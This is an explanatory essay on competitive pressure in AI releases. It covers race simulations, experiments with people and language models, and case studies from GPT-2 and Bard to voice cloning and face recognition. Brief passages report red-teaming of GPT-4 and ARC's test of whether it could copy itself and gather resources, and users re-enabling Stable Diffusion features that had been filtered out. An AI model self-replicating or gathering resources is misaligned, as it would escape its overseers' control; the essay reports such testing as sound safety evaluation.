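Teams were sometimes cautious earlier. Pausing before transformative AI often led to better outcomes, but it required the other teams to cooperate. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected. Secrecy didn't reliably protect a cautious team either, because theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events in the games.

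Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox designed the game, ran it and helped write the review, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed its stories in particular directions. They had also filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Most players came from groups interested in AI strategy and risk, which makes their refusal to delay more striking, since they should have been more cautious than most people. But a bad dice roll had no real consequences for them, and after four or five hours of play some may have wanted to see how the story ended.

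### Safety pledges in simulated races

In computer simulations, researchers can vary how much a party loses by breaking an agreement and see whether the agreement survives. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and others have built a series of these simulations, starting with *To regulate or not* (2019). *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added voluntary pledges.

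Two developers race to complete 100 steps. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays 1 per round. An unsafe developer moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it earns. Each round, they split a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins 10,000. If the risk of disaster is 50%, a developer's average payoffs per round are as follows.

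| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

The payoffs here form another prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers share the prize, so each receives 50 per round from it, plus 2 from the market, minus a safety cost of 1, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize. It receives 150 per round from the prize and 2.4 from the market, but the risk of disaster halves the total to 76.2.

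The simulated developers copy successful strategies instead of working this out. A population of 100 starts with some mix of strategies. One developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is 73% if the other's payoff is 1 higher, and it rises with the difference. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate what share of the time the population spends on each strategy.

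With these payoffs, unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below about 78%. Below about 33%, it also gives the developers as a group the highest payoff. Between about 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over anyway. (For an unsafe speed of *s*, the two thresholds are approximately 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).) From about 67% to 78%, the race becomes an assurance game, but fear of an unsafe rival still makes unsafe behaviour spread.

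An earlier study in the series, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), looked at punishing unsafe developers. Han and colleagues object that punishing all of them also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is low and the developers gain from it. In their alternative, two developers can pledge to be safe before they race, and the pledge binds only if both make it. The population can contain five strategies:

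- pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a rival that breaks it;
- pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish;
- pledge, then be unsafe anyway;
- refuse to pledge, and be unsafe;
- refuse to pledge, but be safe.

A developer that pledges sincerely becomes unsafe if its rival refuses to pledge, much like a company whose safety policy relaxes when a competitor releases first. Developers that never pledged face no punishment.

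Without a penalty, the pledge has no effect, because a cheat facing a developer that keeps its word still earns 76.2, the same as if neither had pledged. Punishment slows the cheat down. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. Developers that pledge and punish then dominate in the lower part of the range where unsafe behaviour would otherwise take over. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, the punisher's speed falls to zero and some cheats survive.

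The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing at no cost to the developers. Halving the penalty makes it less effective, because a developer that breaks its pledge then moves at a speed of 1, as fast as one that keeps it.

These results depend on the chosen payoffs. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If it harmed other people as much as the developer, unsafe behaviour would be best overall only when the risk of disaster was below about 17%, rather than about 33%, and there would be less reason to worry about over-regulation. The prize is also enormous compared with the income from each round, and the race happens only once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Coming second may therefore be worse here than it is for AI companies.

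### Experiments with people and AI agents

Real people behaved quite differently from the simulated developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round, and whoever was ahead at the end of the race won £2. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and the chance was proportionally smaller for a winner who had chosen it less often.

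The experiment was about how to develop a technology, and nobody in it could finish a product and then withhold it. No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested release decisions, with either people or AI agents.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The evolutionary model, at its main settings, had predicted about 99%, 98% and 2% for those three risk levels. At the highest risk, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would expect the equivalent of £1.18 each, compared with 14 pence each for two who always chose Unsafe. The model fit the data best under settings where payoffs barely matter. Under those settings, a player earning 10 units (20 pence) more than another would have only a 52.5% chance of being copied.

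Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that risk-taking in a separate gambling task would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when a rival had just chosen it. This is the experiment's closest parallel to responding to a competitor's launch, but it isn't firm evidence that the rival's choice caused the response. In another analysis, which allowed each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe choices, the association was less than half as strong as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

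The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the difference was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for their first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

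Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with AI language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the models played much more uniformly than people. When the researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

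A short description of the player in the prompt could reverse how a model responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described it as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

The models may not have understood the race they were in. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It got 97% of questions about the rules right but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

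## Chatbots and language models, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, AI companies several times finished a system and then withheld it, an option that none of these experiments gave players. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and later GPT-4, Google withheld its chatbot LaMDA, and Anthropic withheld the first version of Claude. Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots to the public only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The pressure to release GPT-2 came from students and academics who could build copies, while OpenAI already led the market when it withheld GPT-4.

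### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a version about 8% of the full size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam.

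OpenAI expected others to have such a model before long. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and hoped that withholding the model would initially limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss the implications. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected partners studied the full model. Anthropic used a similar form of early access for Mythos Preview in 2026.

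| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Anyone could download a full-size copy made by students |

For several months, other groups with similar models also held back. OpenAI listed some of them in an August update. Hugging Face built a demonstration on GPT-2 and chose not to release the large version. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did not release the large versions of their own model, Grover. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released its text generator only in a size that matched the GPT-2 and Grover models already public. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in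 *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. No model of that size was public in August, so he evidently hadn't gone ahead. This resembles the assurance game, in which each developer is content to wait as long as the others do. The restraint was probably easier to sustain because none of these groups was losing customers by waiting.

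Shortly after OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the full-size GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and trained the model on computing power that Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, which it wasn't, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Four years later, people were still downloading their dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

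OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November (Synced, 2019), almost nine months after announcing it, partly because its writing was only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the public version 6.72. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

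The students' copy probably didn't cause this release. OpenAI already had the capability, and it had said in its August update, before the copy appeared, that it planned to publish the full model within a few months. In November it noted that others had released even larger models since August, and said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete staged release to learn from. It had no safeguards to relax, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it did publish the detector and a description of the model's known biases.

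Replication seems to have mattered more in May. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version, it cited other groups' ability to train a similar model as a factor in the decision. OpenAI was therefore making the marginal-risk argument at the time of the decision. But it was reacting to what others could build, and didn't need a rival to launch first.

Commercial rivalry had little to do with OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI gave the model away, and the people copying it were mostly students and researchers who wanted to study it or disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold it. The case therefore shows how falling marginal risk affects a release decision when almost no revenue is at stake, which is rare among later AI releases.

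OpenAI concluded from the experience that coordination between developers was difficult but possible. In its August report, the company also judged that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release provoked debate but that some researchers still recommend the approach.

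### LaMDA, ChatGPT and Bard

Google announced LaMDA in 2021 and kept it largely in-house. In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. According to CNBC's account of the meeting, reposted by Newsio (2022), chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of AI, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would do it more harm, because people have to trust its answers. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said Google was moving more conservatively than a small start-up would. He also said Google wanted to put language models into real products, and Pichai said it had "a lot" planned for 2023.

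Over the next few weeks, Google told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2023). CNBC also saw documents about tests of a new search page that could use a question-and-answer format. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on LaMDA. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that selected testers would get it first and the public "in the coming weeks". Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

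So Google already had the capability, and the memo is good evidence that it changed its plans because of ChatGPT. It remains unclear how far Google lowered its standards and whether it would have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway.

#### Why Google had waited

People have given three explanations for Google's wait, and ChatGPT's launch would have affected each differently.

Fear of embarrassing errors is the best-supported explanation, because Google's executives gave it as a reason. Dean joked that a model unsure of the facts might tell users that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, former LaMDA product manager Gaurav Nemade also said the company thought hard about damage to its reputation.

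The evidence that Google was protecting its search revenue is more circumstantial. TheWrap and Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, both described what amounts to the replacement effect, and TheWrap pointed out that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation. These were outsiders' inferences, and neither Pichai nor Dean gave revenue as a reason at the meeting.

Dean's list also included safety, bias and toxicity, but in 2022 the executives put more weight on accuracy and trust. Pichai emphasized safety more when he retold the story in 2026.

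In December 2022, before Google announced Bard, an article in TheWrap predicted how ChatGPT would change Google's position. LaMDA would be no safer, but Google would now risk losing the market if it waited. ChatGPT would also draw criticism that Google would otherwise have received, and people would learn from its mistakes to treat chatbots sceptically. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient, predicted that Google would "bite the bullet" and release it if ChatGPT became a real threat.

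#### The disputed review

Google hadn't solved the problem of false answers when it released Bard. In an April 2023 interview quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai said nobody in the field had solved it. Google's precautions included a test phase and a button for checking Bard's answers with an ordinary search. It also presented Bard as an experiment, which risked less of its reputation than changing the answers in its search engine would have.

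Some accounts go further and say that Google overruled its own safety reviewers. *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* (Rowe, 2023) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that employees who tried Bard in February warned that it lied and wasn't ready, in internal messages seen by thousands of colleagues. One employee worried about its advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. Bloomberg reported that Google then overruled a risk assessment in March, the month it opened access to Bard.

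About a year later, a former employee gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. This person claimed that the reviewers considered Bard unsafe, and that their team's director edited their responses before passing the product up to company leaders. The former employee also recalled being told that Google had to get to market because it was losing to ChatGPT. The director defended the decision, saying that Bard was a preview and that such reviews weren't typical for demonstrations. Google said the allegations were old claims from a single former employee and inaccurately described how it launches AI products.

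The staff warnings are better supported than the claim of an overruled review, because many people could see them. Fox Business relied on one anonymous person, who may also have spoken to Bloomberg, so its report doesn't clearly corroborate Bloomberg's. The director's reply suggests a real disagreement about what kind of review a preview needed. If the former employee's account is right, Google lowered its safeguards because of a rival. The director's account implies that Google applied an easier standard to a limited product. That could also have been a response to ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have required anyone to overrule a warning improperly.

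#### Pichai's later account

In 2026 Pichai told an interviewer that Google had built a chatbot like ChatGPT first but chose to hold it back. He explained that LaMDA still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He said it needed more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

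This may well be true, but ChatGPT could still have caused the release. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021, yet got a version into public use within sixteen weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Either little work remained and Google hadn't treated it as urgent, or Google released Bard before finishing it. In both cases, ChatGPT probably determined the date. Dean and Pichai's comments about their plans suggest that Google might have released a chatbot later in 2023 anyway, but they made those comments after ChatGPT was already very popular.

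### The first Claude

Within days of Claude's general release, Anthropic published its explanation for having withheld it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), dated 8 March, says that Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. The company had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The document also says that Anthropic tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress in AI.

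*Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, dates the decision to withhold Claude to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had roughly 50 employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to avoid setting off a race to build larger and possibly more dangerous systems, and the company continued testing Claude internally. He later told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

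In 2026 he told a podcast, NDTV reported, that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He said the company waited until someone else released a chatbot, then concluded that the race had begun and that it could release its own. He thought the wait had "probably" gained the world a few months, but that Anthropic had given up its chance to lead the consumer market.

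This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch ended a developer's restraint. A participant names the launch as the reason, and Anthropic's 2023 explanation supports this, since its condition for deploying Claude depended on what was publicly available rather than on whether Claude had become safer. Anthropic published that explanation before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it must have been comparing Claude with ChatGPT or earlier models.

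However, the fullest account comes from the chief executive, who gave it more than three years later, and it reflects well on his company. Anthropic has published no launch plan from 2022 that would show a change of date. Outsiders can't compare the safeguards on the 2022 version with those on the released model, so it's hard to say how much the extra months of testing achieved. Anthropic, then a start-up of 50 people, may also have needed the time to build a product that customers could use.

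Anthropic would probably have released a version of Claude eventually, even without ChatGPT. The company argued in 2023 that serious safety research requires work on the largest models, which are expensive to train. An organisation with that strategy needs income or investors, and a product makes both easier to get. ChatGPT's launch therefore seems to have determined when Anthropic released Claude, and perhaps how openly it entered the consumer market.

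Amodei compared his choice in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which careful companies lose out to careless ones. But a company in that dilemma would have launched first, and Anthropic didn't. Its behaviour fits the assurance game more closely, at least if its payoffs include the harm it expected from a race.

Whether the delay achieved much depends on what other companies knew. Amodei said that a couple of them could also see how powerful these models were, so keeping Claude private didn't keep the idea secret. The decision did improve Anthropic's standing among people concerned with AI safety. Perrigo reports that many of them took it as evidence of the company's commitment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes language-model releases in its study of "costly signals", statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without a loss. Withholding Claude was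 certainly costly, but Anthropic hadn't publicly promised to hold it, so it could release the model without breaking its word.

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older, weaker model and became the market leader while GPT-4 was still unreleased.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company used the extra time to test the model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and eventually more than 50 people from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI was still testing the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

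OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the launch version. The early version gave more help with planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods. OpenAI trained the launch version to refuse such requests and added classifiers to help detect misuse. It also used data from ChatGPT to reduce false statements. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in general conversation, and 29 points higher when the task was to stick to a supplied text. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were limited and sometimes brittle.

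By this account, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release, which is enough to explain the date without a rival's launch. No competitor had a comparable model on the market, and there is no public sign that OpenAI changed its plans in response to a competitor. But nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to present the wait as careful preparation.

OpenAI was also worried about how its own launch would affect other developers. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one reason for its long period of safety work, and asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 might affect it. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch less would both reduce this risk. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, after substantial testing but without the extra six-month delay. The success of ChatGPT may have made it easier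 for the company to spend so long on testing, whereas testing periods in later years were shorter.

### How the four cases compare

| Model | Time withheld | Who moved first | Safeguards at release | Evidence that a rival caused the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Almost nine months | Brown students, with a free copy | A detector, but no control after download | Weak, because OpenAI had already planned the release |
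| LaMDA, released as Bard | Over a year from its announcement | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | A test phase and a search button; reviewers' objections disputed | Strong for the timing; contested for lower safeguards |
| First Claude | About seven to eleven months, depending on when training ended | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | Further internal testing, with few public details | Strong for the timing, but mostly from Anthropic itself |
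| GPT-4 | About seven months | OpenAI itself | More refusals, classifiers and fewer false statements | None |

The evidence for LaMDA and Claude is strong in different ways. Journalists saw documents that show Google redirecting its staff, but its chief executive emphasizes quality. Anthropic's chief executive says plainly that another company's launch freed him to release Claude, but there are no comparable documents to check his account against. In both cases, the rival's launch explains when the company released its chatbot much better than whether it would ever have done so.

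GPT-4 is a useful baseline because OpenAI held it back for about seven months with no rival launch to respond to. Claude's wait was similar or somewhat longer, so its length alone is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was waiting for another company to launch first.

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened Bard a week later. Google had announced Bard five weeks before GPT-4 came out, so the release dates alone could wrongly suggest that GPT-4 prompted Google to release Bard.

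## Images, video, voices and faces: where restraint ended and where it lasted

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eventually released all four of the language models they had withheld, so we can't learn from those cases when companies keep withholding a capability after a rival launches. Outcomes varied more for withheld systems that generate images and video, copy voices or identify faces. Rivals launched comparable products in all of these fields. Some companies that had held back widened access within weeks, while others waited more than a year or kept the capability restricted.

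### Images: DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. The leading ones in 2022 were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to captioned pictures. OpenAI was cautious with the technology from the start. Its model *GLIDE* (2021) had 3.5 billion parameters, but the company released only a smaller version trained on filtered data.

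In spring 2022, OpenAI opened a stronger model, DALL-E 2, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that the system rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. Some outside testers recommended blocking photorealistic faces altogether, according to a Washington Post article reposted as phpfastnews' *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2024). OpenAI continued to let users generate them but told early users not to share them on social media. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said that removing the feature would have stopped the company from learning how to offer it safely.

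Google announced its own model, Imagen, in May 2022 and released neither the code nor a public demonstration. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) reported that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. The paper gave several reasons for withholding the model. People could use it for harassment or misinformation, and part of its training data came from a public collection in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. Early tests also suggested that Imagen favoured lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes. Its pictures of people were also less realistic than its other pictures. Raters choosing between an Imagen picture and a real photograph judged Imagen's more realistic 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the test left out pictures of people.

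Stability AI, a start-up, took the opposite approach. In August it gave its model, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). It released the model to everyone on 22 August (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022).

#### Why open weights make a difference

Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model that needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the package included a filter for unwanted images, but users could readily adjust it. After some users created child abuse images, the company removed the second version's ability to depict children or sexual content. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, pointed out that users could add these abilities back.

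Midjourney, a rival image generator that launched publicly in July 2022, was a hosted service. Its owner could see what people requested, ban users and tighten the filters, and it employed 40 moderators. If an incumbent releases its own model because a hosted rival already offers the capability, the rival may restrict that capability a month later. If the rival has released open weights, people keep their copies and can modify them, so the harm already possible is more likely to grow than to fall. The marginal-risk argument, that a release adds little to the harm already possible, is therefore stronger and lasts longer when the rival's weights are open.

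Stable Diffusion's open weights also let any company build a product on the model without paying to train its own, so one launch could create many new competitors for OpenAI.

An incumbent's release can still add risk by reaching people who lack a suitable computer or the skill to install a model. That argument was fairly weak here, because Stability AI also ran a website where anyone could try Stable Diffusion, at first for free.

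#### What OpenAI and Google did next

Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in image forensics, argued in *Text-to-image AI* (2022) that Stability AI's release of its image generator had made OpenAI's and Google's decisions to restrict theirs "largely irrelevant". He noted that OpenAI soon loosened its limits.

OpenAI had started loosening its restrictions on DALL·E before Stable Diffusion's release. In June 2022 it let users share realistic faces on social media, and on 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waitlist, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). About four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI let users upload and edit photographs containing faces, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). It dropped the waitlist on 28 September.

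OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the removal of the waitlist to stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and mentions no competitor. Creative Bloq suggested that user demand and the looser rules of rivals such as Stable Diffusion had probably influenced the change in OpenAI's policy on faces. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed its plans. Stable Diffusion may have sped up changes OpenAI was already making.

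The change was also narrower than Farid implied when he described OpenAI as loosening its limits on generating recognisable people. The September announcement was about editing uploaded photographs. At the end of that month, OpenAI still prohibited images of celebrities and politicians, although the Post's reporter found that the filters missed some of them.

Google moved much more slowly. In November 2022 it announced two small demonstrations, one that let people design an imaginary city and another that let them design a monster (9to5Google, *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos*, 2022). Google's cloud customers got Imagen in May 2023 (VentureBeat, *Google adds AI image generation to Search, but there's a catch*), and some users of an experimental version of Google's search engine got it that October. Google offered image generation through Bard in most countries in February 2024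 (Google, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*), about 17 months after Stable Diffusion's release. By then OpenAI had built an image generator into ChatGPT, so competition between chatbots is a more likely cause of the Bard release than Stable Diffusion.

Later that month, Google stopped its chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Competitors offered the function throughout, but Google evidently considered further embarrassment worse than lagging behind them, and began restoring it only in late August.

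### Video: Sora

OpenAI presented Sora, a model that could generate videos up to a minute long, on 15 February 2024, but gave access only to safety testers and some artists and film-makers. In June the start-up Luma AI opened its video generator, Dream Machine, to everyone, and the Chinese company Kuaishou began offering its own generator, Kling, to users in China. Runway, another start-up, opened its Gen-3 Alpha model to paying customers at the start of July. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, almost ten months after presenting it and about six months after Dream Machine's launch.

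These launches may have increased the pressure on OpenAI, but little evidence suggests that they determined Sora's release date. Murati had said in March, before any of the three rival products was available, that Sora would come out later that year. In October, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said the company still had to improve the model, deal with impersonation and other safety problems, and find enough computing power.

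The release supports the explanation about computing power. OpenAI launched a faster version, Sora Turbo, and still had to suspend new sign-ups on the first day because of demand. It also initially let only a small group of users upload pictures of people, so it hadn't abandoned its precautions against impersonation.

The early rivals may not have been fully comparable to Sora, either. Dream Machine made clips of about five seconds, so OpenAI could reasonably have thought Sora would still stand out months later. OpenAI may also have influenced its rivals more than they influenced it, since its demonstration showed every competitor what was possible.

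### Voices: VALL-E, Voicebox and Voice Engine

Three large companies built systems that could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and each decided against a general release.

| System | Company and date announced | Speech needed to copy a voice | Decision at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | Microsoft, January 2023 | 3 seconds | Published the research without the model |
| Voicebox | Meta, June 2023 | 2 seconds | Withheld the model and code because of possible misuse |
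| Voice Engine | OpenAI, March 2024 | 15 seconds | Gave access to a small group of partners |

ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a similar voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, the month Microsoft announced VALL-E. Within weeks, people had used it to make celebrities appear to say offensive things, and the company limited cloning to paying customers. A year later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A security company soon linked the recording to ElevenLabs' software.

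ElevenLabs's experience showed that customers wanted the product, but also that investigators could quickly trace abuse to the company that made the tool. OpenAI announced Voice Engine two months after the New Hampshire calls and cited the risks in an election year. It had developed the system in late 2022 and had already held it back for more than a year while ElevenLabs built a business.

The companies offered some of the capability in restricted forms. From late 2023, Microsoft let approved customers copy a voice through its cloud service if they supplied a recording of the speaker's consent. In June 2024 its researchers presented a stronger system, VALL-E 2, and said they had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. Meta opened a demonstration of Audiobox, Voicebox's successor, in late 2023, but excluded people in Illinois and Texas, which have laws on biometric data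 such as voiceprints. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was offering custom voices to selected business customers and also required recorded consent. These arrangements may have changed during 2026.

In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, an open-weight speech model that could imitate a voice from a sample. It took down the code the following month, saying people had used the model in ways it hadn't intended, but copies were already circulating. The release suggests that Microsoft's caution about VALL-E wasn't a consistent policy across the company. A separate research team may have judged the risk differently, and one team's decision is enough to end restraint when anyone can download the weights.

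### Faces: Google, Facebook and Clearview

Face search identifies a stranger from a photograph. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said Google had built this technology and withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways. In 2017 a Facebook engineer showed colleagues a similar system, which used a phone fixed to the brim of a hat to speak the names of people in view. Facebook used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs, but it never offered users a way to identify strangers.

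Clearview AI, a start-up, did build such a service and sold it to police forces. The New York Times revealed in January 2020 that the company had collected more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its product. Google, Facebook and other companies demanded that it stop copying pictures from their sites, and none of them launched a competing service. In November 2021 Facebook also shut down its own tagging system, saying it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints.

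#### The Illinois law

Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation when it closed the system, but it had also just paid heavily for running it. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's faceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Collecting a million residents' faceprints without consent could cost a company at least $1 billion.

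In 2021, a judge approved Facebook's $650 million settlement of a case over its tagging system. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos. In 2024, Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a similar case under Texas law for $1.4 billion. These cases all concerned milder uses than identifying strangers, so the companies had good reason to expect worse if they launched a face search.

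The Illinois law also applied to Clearview. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States, and to sell to nobody in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Another group of plaintiffs later accepted a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, because the company didn't have enough money for a conventional settlement. A start-up has less to lose than Google or Meta, which could lose billions, so the same law may restrain an incumbent far more than the rival that launches first.

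#### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Meta has since considered bringing face recognition back. It planned to add a feature called Name Tag to its Ray-Ban smart glasses as soon as 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). The feature would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. An internal document showed that Meta had been discussing the release since early 2025.

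In June 2026, WIRED found inactive code for the feature in the glasses' companion app. Meta had added the main components starting in January, Android Authority (2026) reported, and people had installed the app on more than 50 million phones. The system was complete. *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says that, if switched on, it would have turned a face into a numerical signature and compared it with profiles stored on the phone, without notifying the person being identified. This search would have been narrower than Clearview's, which covers billions of pictures. Meta called the work exploratory and removed the code the day after WIRED's report.

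Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credit public outcry for the removal. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against the feature, but the timing makes their explanation hard to dispute. In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was still exploring several uses for facial recognition, including help for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

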